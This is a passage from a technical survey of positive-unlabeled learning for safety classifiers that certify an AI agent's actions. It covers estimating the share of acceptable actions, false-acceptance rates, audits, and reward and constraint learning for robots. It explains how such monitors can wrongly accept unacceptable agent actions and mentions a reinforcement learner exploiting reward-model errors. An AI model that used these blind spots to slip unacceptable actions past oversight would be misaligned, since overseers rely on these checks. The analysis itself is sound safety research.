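The classifier that supplied the confidences was trained on 10,000 items with labels for both classes. A team with that much labeled data would hardly need PU learning. Confidences from human annotators are a more realistic test, and with them the gains mostly disappear. On the photographs, the annotators' average confidence was close to 1, so their confidences added almost nothing.

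### Estimating only the share of positives

Estimating how common positives are does not always require modeling each item's propensity. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* divides the labeled positives into clusters. For each cluster, it uses a version of the smallest-ratio method to estimate the share of the unlabeled data made up of positives of that type, then adds up the shares. Uneven labeling between clusters does not bias the total, because each cluster has its own estimate.

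In a simulation with five unevenly labeled subtypes, the algorithm found five or six clusters, and its total estimate was close to the true share at every value from 1 to 50 percent. On six real datasets with uneven labeling, it was the only one of six methods whose estimates stayed close to the truth throughout.

The approach requires SCAR to hold within each cluster, and each cluster needs an anchor set. In the log where reviewers favor borderline actions, 5,400 of the 8,200 uncertified actions are routine and 2,800 are borderline. If the group is the only recorded feature, the two estimates are 5,400/8,200 and 2,800/8,200, which add up to 100 percent instead of the true share of 88 percent. If the log also records which borderline actions are read-only, the second estimate falls to 1,800/8,200 and the total is correct.

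The labeled examples must also include every type of positive. If reviewers never certify a type, such as the database repairs, the total omits it and is usually too low.

### When the positives have changed

Reweighting cannot help if the labeled positives come from an earlier period and have little in common with the present ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that learning is still possible if the negatives have stayed the same. Their method requires an unlabeled sample from each period and the share of positives in both. It works in two steps:

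1. Use the old labels and the old unlabeled sample to estimate each old item's probability of being negative. Weighting the old items by these probabilities gives a stand-in for a sample of negatives.
2. Train a classifier on these negatives and the new unlabeled sample. This is PU learning with the classes reversed.

They also combined both steps into a single risk estimate, PURR, so that errors in the first step don't carry over into the second. The table shows error rates. PUc, an earlier method, allows for a change in features but assumes that items with the same features keep the same probability of being positive.

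| Labeled positives → present positives | Two-step | PURR | PUc | nnPU | Trained on present labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of vehicle → the same | 15.5% | 14.1% | 13.8% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Airplanes → four kinds of vehicle | 15.1% | 13.8% | 20.6% | 27.4% | 9.8% |
| Cats and dogs → airplanes and cars | 11.2% | 14.1% | 33.1% | 47.5% | 7.7% |
| Spam from 2005 → spam from 2007 | 25.1% | 27.5% | 34.6% | 40.5% | 0.6% |

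The new methods do slightly worse than nnPU when nothing has changed, but much better when the positives have changed. The spam test violated their assumption that only the positives change, because the legitimate mail also came from different sources. The new methods still beat the alternatives, but their error rate was 25 percent, far above the 0.6 percent possible with current labels.

In spam filtering, the positives are the harmful items, and spam plausibly changes faster than legitimate mail. When positive means safe, the same assumption allows for new safe actions but not new unsafe ones. If a new version of an agent takes a kind of unacceptable action that the old log doesn't contain, the method will treat it as positive and accept it.

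The opposite case, in which safe actions stay the same and unsafe ones change, is much easier. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that ordinary PU learning handles it, using the old labels with a fresh unlabeled sample. If both classes change freely, learning is impossible without more data or assumptions.

### Recording how reviewers choose

All these methods make assumptions about how the examples were labeled, but the company in the example could often find this out instead. Bekker and Davis observe that the propensity is known when someone understands how the positives were selected. A hospital, for example, may have a protocol for whom to test. Even if the records keep only the positive results, the protocol gives each patient's chance of being tested. That chance is the propensity if the test misses no cases and every positive result is recorded.

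The company can do the same by drawing actions for review at random, with probabilities it sets and records. It can still review doubtful cases more often. If reviewers check 10 percent of routine actions and 40 percent of borderline ones, and certify every acceptable action they check, the propensities are 0.1 and 0.4. The weights then give the right totals on average without an anchor set or an estimate of π.

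If the company can't randomize, it should at least record what determined the choice, such as the queue an action came from or the rule that flagged it. SAR-EM requires knowing which features the propensity depends on, and these records show which ones they are.

The recorded probabilities cover only whether an action is selected for review. If reviewers hesitate to certify acceptable borderline actions, the true propensity for those actions is lower than the recorded one, and the weighted count of acceptable actions will be too low. This error is on the conservative side, and a second review of some uncertified actions would show how large it is.

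Every kind of action should also have some chance of review. Reviewing 5 percent of the 500 database repairs would take about 25 reviews, and some repairs would then receive certificates. If the company also keeps a list of the actions reviewed, it learns which ones failed. In this example, reviewers would reject about 400 of the roughly 1,600 borderline actions they examined, giving the company the verified negatives it lacked.

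## Choosing thresholds and measuring error without negative labels

Suppose the company never kept a list of failed reviews and trains a classifier on richer features than the two groups. It can still measure false rejections directly by holding back some certified actions from training, running the classifier on them and counting the rejections. Under SCAR, these actions are a random sample of all acceptable ones, so if the classifier accepts 98 percent of them, its false rejection rate is about 2 percent.

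No such count gives the false acceptance rate, the share of unacceptable actions that the classifier accepts. The company has to infer it by subtraction. Let t be the acceptance rate on held-out positives and u the acceptance rate on unlabeled data that represent the whole population. As in the uPU risk, u − πt is the share of the population that the classifier falsely accepts, and dividing it by the share of negatives gives

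false acceptance rate = (u − πt) / (1 − π).

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) states this formula and traces it to a 2004 study of proteins.

If the classifier accepts 90 percent of the log and 98 percent of the held-out certified actions, the answer depends heavily on π:

| π | False acceptance rate | False acceptances per 10,000 actions |
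|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 31% | 376 |
| 0.90 | 18% | 180 |
| 0.918 | 0.4% | 4 |

Changing π by less than 0.04 can change the estimated share of unacceptable actions that a classifier accepts from nearly a third to almost none. Estimates of π are often off by about that much, so a dangerous classifier can easily appear safe.

### How errors in π carry over

Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out how the inferred rate changes with the assumed share of positives, π. The slope is (u − t)/(1 − π)², which is −8 for this classifier at π = 0.9, so adding 0.01 to π lowers the inferred rate by about 8 percentage points. If half of the actions were acceptable, a classifier with the same two error rates would have a slope of −1.6.

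They also proved that overstating π, the share of positives, makes any classifier that beats random guessing look better than it is. Estimates of π err in this direction when some unacceptable actions look routine. In tests on 12 datasets, Jain and colleagues likewise found that performance figures corrected with an estimated share tended to be too high.

Their results on a set of bank records, about 10 percent of them positive, show that a correction can make the AUC estimate less accurate. The true AUC was 0.884. Counting every unlabeled record as negative gave an estimate that was off by 0.04 on average. Correcting it with the true share of positives cut the error to 0.007, but correcting it with an estimated share raised the error to about 0.1, because the estimated share was off by 0.24 on average.

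Claesen and colleagues recommend using a range for π instead of a single value. The low end gives a pessimistic estimate of the classifier's performance and the high end an optimistic one. For the log, a range of 0.88 to 0.918 for π gives a false acceptance rate from 0.4 to 31 percent, which reflects the uncertainty in π but is too wide to be of much use.

Sampling error widens the range further. If the company measures t on 500 held-out certificates and u on 10,000 fresh actions, the inferred rate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 percentage points, even when π is known exactly. Most of this error comes from the certificates, because the formula multiplies any error in t by π/(1 − π), which is nine here.

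As in training, the estimate can turn negative, which happens here for any π above 0.918. Jain and colleagues warn of this and delete points outside the range from 0 to 1 when they reconstruct an ROC curve. A safety team should investigate such points before deleting them, since they may mean that π is too high or that the certificates are not a random sample.

Wrong certificates are less of a problem here. Suppose 1 percent of the certified actions are really unacceptable. Jain and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case. With π = 0.9, it gives a false acceptance rate of 10 percent, while the ordinary formula overestimates it at 18 percent. If the company had instead estimated π from the same certificates, using an anchor set, it would have got 0.9/0.99 = 0.909. The ordinary formula also gives 10 percent with that value, because the error in π cancels the error from the wrong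 certificates.

Sanderson and Scott extend the subtraction to several known classes. If the company knew what share of the log each type of acceptable action made up, it could subtract the accepted actions of each type separately. Reviewers could then favor some types over others, as long as they picked at random within each type. But the company would need a good estimate of every share, and the errors in those estimates would add up.

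### Auditing accepted actions

Checking some of the accepted actions by hand avoids the subtraction. The classifier accepts 9,000 of the 10,000 actions in the log. Reviewers who checked a random 200 of these 9,000 would expect to find about eight unacceptable actions if π were 0.88, four if it were 0.90, and probably none if it were 0.918. Even with only 75 checks, they would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one if π were 0.88.

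An audit of this size gives only a rough count. If reviewers find four unacceptable actions among the 200, the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 450 among all 9,000, which is no narrower than the range in the table. If they find 20 among 1,000, the interval narrows to about 110 to 280. The audit has the advantage of not requiring us to know π or assume SCAR. It requires only that the actions are chosen at random and that reviewers judge them correctly.

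A clean audit can miss many unacceptable actions. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 200 actions, the 9,000 could still contain about 130 unacceptable ones, roughly 13 percent of all unacceptable actions in the log. If the 9,000 contained only ten, reviewers would have to check about 2,300 actions to be 95 percent sure of catching at least one.

The audit of accepted actions gives the number of false acceptances but not the total number of unacceptable actions. Checking 100 of the 1,000 rejected actions as well would provide an estimate of that total. About 82 would be unacceptable, which implies about 820 among all the rejected actions, so the false acceptance rate would be about 180/(180 + 820) = 18 percent. The two audits also give an estimate of π.

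Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, describe a check of this kind as the ideal way to evaluate a classifier in real use. They suggest finding the true labels of at least some of the unlabeled items that the classifier scores as very likely to be positive. That suits a biologist choosing which genes to test, but for a safety check it would leave out the accepted actions closest to the cut-off, where false acceptances are most likely.

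### Ranking items without knowing π

π is needed to measure false acceptances, but not to find the classifier that makes the fewest. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) proved this in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* for a detector that learns from normal items and an unlabeled mix of normal items and novelties. Their normal items correspond to acceptable actions and their novelties to unacceptable ones.

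The argument rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. Suppose a test may wrongly reject at most a fixed share α of the positives. The lemma says that the test with the fewest false acceptances ranks items by the ratio of the negative density to the positive density, p₋(x)/p₊(x), and rejects those with the highest values. Nobody can estimate that ratio directly without negatives. But dividing the mixture formula by p₊(x) gives

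p(x)/p₊(x) = π + (1 − π) × p₋(x)/p₊(x).

The left side compares the population with the positives, and samples are available from both. Since π is constant, the two ratios rank all items in the same order. So the best test of positives against unlabeled data is also the best test of positives against negatives, as long as the unlabeled data contain some negatives.

In practice, the company would do the following:

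1. Choose a tolerable false rejection rate, such as 2 percent.
2. Train a classifier to tell certified actions from unlabeled ones.
3. Place the cut-off so that the classifier rejects 2 percent of the held-out certified actions.

Liu and colleagues' recall target works in much the same way. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, with a rich enough family of rules, the false acceptance rate approaches the lowest possible value as the samples grow, whatever the two distributions are.

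How quickly it does so depends on how rare the negatives are. If a rule accepts slightly more of the population than the best rule does, or rejects slightly more positives than allowed, its excess false acceptance rate is at most

(excess share of the population accepted + π × excess false rejection rate) / (1 − π).

With π = 0.9 and both excesses at half a percentage point, the limit is 9.5 points.

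One-class methods typically reject whatever is unusual. Blanchard and colleagues show that this is the best policy only if negatives are spread evenly over the region where positives occur. If an agent repeated a harmful action many times, and it looked like a common acceptable one, a one-class detector would accept it, but a comparison with the unlabeled log would detect it.

When the log contains no unacceptable actions, the verified and unlabeled examples have the same distribution, and the classifier can do no better than chance. One suggested remedy is to add a small number of artificial items, spread evenly over the feature space, to the unlabeled sample. Any real negatives will far outnumber the artificial items, which then have little effect. If there are no real negatives, the classifier learns to reject unusual items, as a one-class method would.

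### Limiting false acceptances takes more

The Neyman–Pearson rule limits the false rejection rate and minimizes false acceptances within that limit, but many false acceptances may remain. If the only feature is whether an action is routine or borderline, the best rule that rejects at most 2 percent of acceptable actions accepts every routine action and a random 94 percent of the borderline ones. This rule still accepts 94 percent of the unacceptable actions.

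A safety team would rather do the reverse by fixing a limit on the false acceptance rate and rejecting as few acceptable actions as possible within it. The same ranking works for both goals. But to set the threshold, the team must find where the false acceptance rate, (u − πt)/(1 − π), falls below the limit, and calculating that rate requires π.

PU data alone give only an upper bound on π. If SCAR holds exactly, π for the log could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.9, so the false acceptance rate of the classifier with u = 0.90 and t = 0.98 could be anywhere from 18 to 88 percent.

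Assuming irreducibility would let the company determine the share of negatives exactly only if it had unlimited data. Blanchard and colleagues proved that with finite samples, apart from special cases such as a fixed and finite list of possible items, no method can give an upper confidence limit on this share that is both useful and valid for all distributions, because the negatives may be arbitrarily hard to tell from the positives. A company can therefore become confident from this evidence that a log contains unacceptable actions, but not that it contains fewer than some number of them. A confidence limit on false acceptances requires either a stronger assumption about the negatives or some verified labels.

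### Choosing between classifiers

Developers usually train many versions of a classifier with different settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Wang and colleagues found that many PU methods rely on validation sets with labels for both classes. They object that this contradicts the premise of PU learning, and that anyone who has verified negatives could train on them. According to their comparison, PU-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, also relies on such validation sets.

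They propose two substitutes that require no negative labels. The first is proxy accuracy:

2πt + (share of the population rejected).

Subtracting π from this gives the true accuracy under SCAR. For the classifier above, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 − 0.9 = 96.4 percent. Accuracy is high even though the classifier accepts 18 percent of unacceptable actions, but a team can weight false acceptances more heavily, as in the training objective.

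An error in π matters less when comparing classifiers than when estimating the false acceptance rate, because it affects all candidates similarly. If two classifiers accept the same share of held-out positives, the one that accepts less of the population is better, whatever π is.

The second substitute is proxy AUC, the chance that a labeled positive scores above an unlabeled item. Wang and colleagues proved that, apart from sampling error, the classifier with the higher proxy AUC also has the higher true AUC, and computing it does not take π. When the unlabeled data represent the population, the relation is

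proxy AUC = (1 − π) × true AUC + π/2.

At π = 0.9, a perfect ranking scores 0.55 and a random one 0.50, so the useful range is only 0.05 wide. The sampling error with 500 held-out positives is about 0.013. Comparing classifiers on the same items cancels some of this error, but small improvements would still be hard to detect when most of the data is acceptable.

Claesen and colleagues give an example that seems to contradict the proof, in which two models swap AUC rankings when the assumed share of positives rises from 0 to 10 percent. The exact relation is the same increasing line for every model, so it cannot change their order. The reversal must come from how their method handles finite samples.

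A classifier can also rank examples well but have a bad cut-off. In one of the benchmark's image tasks, choosing versions of the P³MIX-E method by proxy AUC led to classifiers that had a true AUC of 0.926 but labeled every image positive. Anyone who selects by AUC then has to set the cut-off separately, for example with held-out positives.

### Putting the certified actions back

The false acceptance formula and proxy accuracy both assume that u describes the whole population. In one-sample data, the leftover unlabeled items do not represent the population. In the log, 87.8 percent of them are acceptable, compared with 90 percent of the population.

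This small gap can hide nearly all the false acceptances. The classifier that accepts 98 percent of acceptable actions and 18 percent of unacceptable ones accepts 88.2 percent of the uncertified actions (7,056 of the 7,200 acceptable ones and 180 of the 1,000 unacceptable ones). Using this figure with π = 0.9 gives an estimated false acceptance rate of 0.4 percent. The company can get the correct 18 percent either by using π = 0.878 or by adding the certified actions back, which makes u 90 percent again.

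Wang and colleagues showed that the same mistake is common in published comparisons of training methods. Researchers often create one-sample data and then use it to train methods that expect two samples, such as uPU. Each labeled positive is removed from the unlabeled set, so these methods became less accurate as the number of labeled positives grew, even though more labels should help. As with uPU on the log, the correction is to include the labeled positives in the unlabeled data whenever the method computes its loss on unlabeled items.

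The table shows the effect on one task, where five of the ten CIFAR-10 image classes are positive. Proxy accuracy determined which version of each method to keep. The false acceptance rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Method | Accuracy, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| uPU | 80.2% → 85.9% | 24% → 15% |
| nnPU | 82.0% → 85.5% | 27% → 17% |
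| PUSB | 81.5% → 86.2% | 29% → 13% |
| Dist-PU | 81.6% → 87.1% | 29% → 17% |
| VPU | 84.9% → 86.4% | 10% → 16% |

For most methods, the correction removes a third or more of the false acceptances. VPU also gains accuracy, but only by accepting more images of both classes, which raises its false acceptance rate by more than half. The gains are also less consistent than Wang and colleagues suggest. With a different choice of positive classes, uPU improved from 66.2 to 77.2 percent, but Dist-PU fell from 73.5 to 72.6 percent.

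### A benchmark of 17 methods

With the correction in place, Wang and colleagues compared 17 PU methods on two sets of photographs, one of handwritten digits and one of letters. They divided each set into positives and negatives in two ways. For each method, they tried ten random settings on each of three splits of the data and tested the chosen classifiers on items with true labels.

No method won everywhere. On the four photograph tasks, with proxy accuracy as the selection rule, four different methods had the highest accuracy:

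| Task | Best method | Accuracy | CVIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first division | Dist-PU, corrected | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, second division | PUSB, corrected | 79.1% | 78.5% |
| ImageNette, first division | P³MIX-C | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| ImageNette, second division | CVIR | 76.6% | 76.6% |

CVIR, which discards likely positives during training, was never more than about 1.6 points behind the best method. Older methods also performed well. Corrected uPU, from 2015, came within 1.2 points of the best method on the first task. Many of these gaps are no larger than the variation between splits, so the order of the leading methods means little.

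The benchmark also shows how much the lack of negative labels hurts model selection. On the first CIFAR-10 task, selecting models with true labels instead of proxy accuracy raised test accuracy by 0.3 to 2.6 points for every method except Holistic-PU, which reached 81.8 percent with true labels and 50.2 percent with proxy accuracy. A published result that used negative labels for validation could therefore badly mislead someone who has none.

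### What simulated labels leave untested

Each dataset in the benchmark started out fully labeled, and a random procedure then hid the labels, giving every positive the same chance of keeping its own. Hiding known labels is standard practice; Saunders and Freitas reviewed 51 papers that proposed PU methods and found that 42 tested them on data of this general kind, with positives hidden among the negatives. The approach allows exact measurement, but the results carry over to real data only if real labels behave like the simulated ones.

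They also found that nine of the 42 papers tried only one level of hiding, which ranged from 15 percent of the positives in one paper to all but one positive in another. Wang and colleagues also use a single level in their main comparison. Half of the classes in each of their photograph tasks are positive, so none of these tasks resembles a log in which 90 or 99 percent of actions are acceptable. Their benchmark uses datasets of at most 20,000 items and does not cover estimating π.

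Measures that suit rare positives can mislead on such a log. Saunders and Freitas recommend F1 over accuracy, since a classifier that rejects everything is very accurate when positives are rare. They also recommend reporting precision and recall separately, but only five of the 51 papers reported precision and only seven reported recall. In the log, however, accepting everything gives a precision of 90 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 0.95. The rule's failure is visible in its false acceptance rate, which is 100 percent.

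Random hiding is also a poor test of methods designed for biased labels, such as PUe, because their corrections are unnecessary in that setting. The proxy measures assume SCAR too. Saunders and Freitas found that five papers reported F1 scores on real PU data without mentioning that the scores were estimates that depended on this assumption.

The table applies the false acceptance formula, with the true π of 0.9, to the earlier case of a slight preference for borderline actions, in which 60 percent of the certificates went to routine actions.

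| Rule | u | t | Inferred false acceptance rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept routine actions only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 0% |
| Accept borderline actions only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | 100% |

The rule that accepts every unacceptable action appears safer than the rule that accepts none of them, and neither figure is implausible enough to raise suspicion. Checking 20 random actions accepted by each rule would almost certainly reveal the mistake, because a quarter of the borderline actions are unacceptable and none of the routine ones are.

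## Learning constraints and rewards from safe demonstrations

In robotics, the verified positives are often demonstrations. A person, or a controller that already works, performs a task correctly a few dozen times, and a robot then practices it. Every state (a snapshot of the robot and its surroundings) in the demonstrations counts as acceptable. The robot's own practice is unlabeled, and only some of it is as good as the demonstrations, in a proportion that changes as the robot improves.

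Most of these robots use reinforcement learning. The learning program, or agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks its actions) to increase that reward. Engineers often struggle to specify the right reward or list the states a robot must avoid, and researchers have used PU learning to infer both.

### Imitation when the agent starts to succeed

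Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is a common way to imitate demonstrations. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish demonstrated states from the agent's states, which are unlabeled but all treated as negatives. The discriminator gives each state s a score D(s) between 0 and 1, and the agent's reward is −log(1 − D(s)), which is high for states that resemble demonstrated ones.

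*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) argues that training a discriminator to separate expert states from agent states works only while the agent is incompetent. Once the agent lifts an object much as the expert does, the discriminator can tell their states apart only by irrelevant details such as lighting. Good behavior then receives as little reward as bad behavior, and the agent stops improving.

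To fix this, they train the discriminator to separate success from failure. Demonstrations are the positives, the agent's stored experience is the unlabeled data, and the nnPU risk replaces the discriminator's usual objective. The rest of GAIL stays the same. A positive here is a state typical of success at the task, and such states are not always safe.

Xu and Denil tested the method on three simulated tasks: walking on two legs, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. The discriminators received only camera images. Agents trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations, 50 for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. The baselines were plain GAIL and a stronger version that added random changes to the images and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

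The results are learning curves averaged over five runs. Every method came close to the expert's performance in walking. In lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the start and the agent failed to learn, while the nnPU version nearly matched the expert and learned faster than the stronger baseline. In stacking, the stronger baseline began to overfit after 10 million steps, and the nnPU version beat it by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible performance.

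Held-out demonstrations show the overfitting directly. As the lifting agent improved, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it was trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The nnPU discriminator accepted both throughout.

A much larger study was less favorable to the PU loss. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying dozens of design choices, including this loss. Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a discriminator's output can change, worked best overall, and dropout did nearly as well. Both methods keep the agent's data labeled as negative, so overfitting can be reduced without relabeling that data.

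The PU loss beat spectral normalization on the only two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robot hand. However, it was sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate. Clipping the estimated loss improved results on the walking and running tasks but made them much worse on the robot-hand tasks.

### A fixed π for a changing agent

The share of successes in the agent's experience should rise during training, but Xu and Denil use a single π for each task. They searched for values that worked and chose 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. In lifting, the discriminator classified everything as a failure when π was low and everything as a success when it was high. At 0.5 it classified both held-out demonstrations and held-out failures correctly. A search like this needs known failures or a true reward to score the results, and a real user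 may have neither, although the simulations supplied both.

Kato and colleagues' result for the logarithmic loss implies that an ideal discriminator's scores scale with the stated π divided by the true one. If the stated π is 0.5, a state needs only a 5 percent chance of being a success to score 0.5 when 5 percent of the agent's states are successes, but a 90 percent chance when 90 percent are.

So the discriminator applies a looser standard to a beginner's states than to a skilled agent's, which may be part of why a fixed π works. But its scores can't be read as probabilities that a state is acceptable. Xu and Denil also note that by the end of training the discriminator accepted about half of the lifting agent's states, in line with the chosen π of 0.5. This is weak evidence that 0.5 was right, because the objective pushes the accepted share toward whatever π is chosen.

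The moving π is less of a problem with recorded experience, since the recordings don't change. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses recorded experience, and its agents improved as the amount of unlabeled experience grew. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2023) uses several PU classifiers to pick expert-like behavior out of mixed robot recordings, then trains a policy to copy it.

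*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reverses this mapping, treating the agent's own behavior as the labeled class and the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture, because some demonstrations are poor.

### Rewards outside the rated data

Xu and Denil apply the same objective to a second problem. A reward model trained to predict people's ratings of states can make large errors outside the rated states, which cover only a small part of what the agent can reach. Reinforcement learning tends to find those errors. In the lifting task, an agent earned high predicted reward after dropping the object, because its gripper was out of the camera's view.

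Their solution is to train a second discriminator, with rated states as positives and the agent's states as unlabeled data. The agent receives the predicted reward where D(s) exceeds 0.5 and zero elsewhere. "Positive" here means that the reward model is reliable in that state, so even a state with a low rating counts as positive. The method assumes that predicted rewards are never negative. Otherwise, a reward of zero could make unfamiliar states more attractive than states known to be bad.

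They compared five versions on the same three tasks: the reward model alone, an ensemble that takes the lowest of several predictions, and the reward model with each of three discriminators (ordinary, uPU and nnPU). In walking, all three discriminators helped, while the ensemble did well at first and then got worse. In lifting, only the nnPU version matched agents trained on the true reward. The rewards were too high without a discriminator and too low with an ordinary one. In stacking, the version with the ordinary discriminator kept pace early on and then fell behind.

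In a further lifting test, Xu and Denil changed the shape of the other objects on the table, so that every image in the training data differed visibly from every image the agent produced. Both nnPU methods still beat their ordinary counterparts. PU theory doesn't explain this success, because SCAR clearly doesn't hold and a flexible enough classifier could separate the two sets perfectly. The objective pushes the discriminator to accept some of the agent's states, but which ones depends on the network's design. Xu and Denil leave the choice of a suitable design to future work.

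A human teacher's corrections are another kind of label. In *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026), a teacher occasionally corrects a robot, and the rest of the robot's experience is unlabeled. Later versions of the policy propose new actions for situations the robot has already encountered, and training uses the proposals on which those versions agree. These proposals can still be wrong, so training accepts a range of actions around each one. On a real tomato-picking task, the method raised the success rate from 40 to 80 percent with the same human feedback. It is not PU learning, because it never classifies the robot's past actions as good or bad.

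### Forbidden states behind profitable shortcuts

A reward defines what a robot should pursue, and a constraint defines which states it should avoid. Baiyu Peng and Aude Billard use PU learning to infer constraints when the reward is known, for example when the robot should take the shortest path. They build on an idea from earlier work that if a robot finds a trajectory with a higher reward than the demonstrator's, the demonstrator presumably had a reason not to take it. At least one state on that trajectory is then forbidden, but it isn't known which one, so they treat all the states on it as unlabeled and the demonstrated states as positive.

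Peng and Billard's first version, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), assumes SCAR and uses Elkan and Noto's correction, which lowers the cut-off on the raw scores to 0.5c. Peng and Billard set c by hand, and their cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to c = 0.4 and c = 0.6.

They also describe a problem they call "constraint forgetting". Once the policy learns to avoid a forbidden region, its new trajectories contain no examples from that region, and the classifier may gradually go back to classifying it as allowed. A memory buffer prevents this by storing the lowest-scoring states from each round for use in later rounds. On a course with an irregular obstacle, removing the buffer made the learned constraint's accuracy fluctuate.

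The second version drops SCAR. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, use a two-step method, PUCL, that repeats this cycle:

1. Train the policy to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding the states that the current constraint forbids.
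2. Run it from the demonstrations' starting points, and keep only trajectories that earn enough compared with the matching demonstration. This policy filter stops a badly trained policy from casting suspicion on harmless states.
3. Measure each remaining state's average distance to its nearest one to three demonstrated states. Mark it as forbidden if the distance exceeds a threshold d_r.
4. Mark one more state from each trajectory, the one closest to those already marked, in case the true boundary runs nearer to the demonstrations than d_r.
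5. Train a classifier to separate demonstrated states from marked ones, including those in the memory buffer.

The lower the threshold d_r, the more cautious the robot is, because it treats more states as forbidden. At zero, it forbids nearly every state that no demonstrator visited. In a position task, d_r is roughly the distance that demonstrators keep from obstacles.

When there are many features of different kinds, the threshold has no such meaning. For a simulated running robot with 18 features, Peng and Billard assumed that about 80 percent of an unconstrained policy's states were forbidden, which amounts to guessing that π is about 0.2. They then picked the threshold to match.

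The filter also has a weakness when rewards are negative. It keeps a trajectory if (1 − δ) times its reward is at least the demonstration's reward, where δ allows for imperfect demonstrators. This is stricter than a plain comparison when rewards are positive, but in the reaching tasks the reward is minus the path length. Taken literally, the rule with δ = 0.03, the value used in one of these tasks, would also keep paths up to 3 percent longer than the demonstration, which are no evidence of a violation.

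### Accuracy and violations in four environments

The four simulated tasks were avoiding an irregular obstacle in a plane (four demonstrations), avoiding tall cylinders in three dimensions (ten), respecting unstated speed limits (30), and keeping the running robot out of a blocked region (30). The main baseline was maximum-entropy constraint learning (MECL), which treats every state the policy visits as forbidden during training. When the policy and the demonstrations visit the same state, training pushes that state's label toward both forbidden and allowed, much as happens with GAIL's discriminator.

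The table gives the published figures. IoU (intersection over union) is the overlap of the learned and true forbidden regions divided by the size of their union, so 1 is a perfect match. The last row shows results when the trained policy is replaced with one that mathematically bends a simple planned motion around the forbidden region.

| Task | Method | IoU | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
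| Speed limits | PUCL | 0.87 | 3.5% |
| Speed limits | MECL | 0.77 | 28.1% |
| Cylinders | PUCL, trained policy | 0.46 | 0.47% |
| Cylinders | PUCL, bent motion | 0.42 | 0.15% |

Results for the other two tasks appear only as curves. On the irregular obstacle, PUCL's violations fell almost to zero, and it beat MECL on both measures. With the running robot, PUCL had the highest IoU but only the second-lowest violation rate.

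Constraint accuracy and policy performance both matter when comparing methods. In the appendix to their first paper, Peng and Billard reran a published comparison and found that two methods had learned equally accurate constraints, and that one had looked better only because its policy had trained better.

### Does SCAR fail here?

Peng and Billard reject SCAR because it would require the demonstrator and the policy to visit the safe states in similar proportions. Suppose a demonstrator approaches an obstacle and goes around it, while a policy that doesn't know about the obstacle goes straight through. The two would visit the safe states in different proportions.

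| Region | Share of demonstrated states | Share of policy's states | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach (safe) | 30% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Detour (safe) | 70% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Obstacle (forbidden) | 0% | 40% | 0.00 |

The raw scores come from an ideal classifier that gives the two sets equal weight. Sixty percent of the policy's states are safe, but the smallest-ratio method estimates that share as zero because the policy never takes the detour. The highest raw score gives c = 1, which leaves the cut-off at 0.5, so the robot would forbid the approach it shares with the demonstrator.

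Yet a cut-off of 0.2, as in their first version, classifies all three regions correctly. Any cut-off below 0.33 also works, because no forbidden state looks like a demonstrated one. The argument against SCAR is therefore a sound objection to estimating c or π from these data, but it is less convincing against a low cut-off set by hand, which can work despite uneven visiting rates as long as demonstrators visit each safe region at least occasionally.

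That last condition also applies to PUCL. The PUCL paper says that two-step methods need only separable classes, but the distance rule also needs a demonstration within d_r of every safe state that a suspect trajectory visits. If demonstrators are nearly optimal, the policy filter protects entirely safe trajectories, because those can't have much higher reward than the demonstrations, but it doesn't protect the safe parts of an unsafe trajectory. For example, a robot that cuts through an obstacle may come out into open space where no demonstrator went, and the distance rule marks that space as forbidden.

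In the cylinder task, PUCL excluded many safe positions along with the forbidden ones. With the trained policy, it ruled out 94.2 percent of the forbidden positions, a false acceptance rate of 5.8 percent, but only 47.6 percent of the positions it ruled out were forbidden. For every 100 forbidden positions, it excluded about 94 of them and about 104 safe ones. Having only ten demonstrations probably contributed to these errors. The trade-off may be a good one for a robot near fragile objects, and the average of one violation in about 200 steps is low.

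The excess matters more when a constraint is reused for a different task. Peng and Billard reused a constraint learned around four cups with new starting points and goals, and the robot still avoided the cups. But the robot could be unable to reach a goal in a safe area that the demonstrations didn't cover. PUCL can also miss a forbidden area, because it marks only states that high-reward trajectories enter. If none of these trajectories enters the area, the classifier has no example of it, and the robot could go straight through it on the way to a new goal.

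### Avoiding violations during learning

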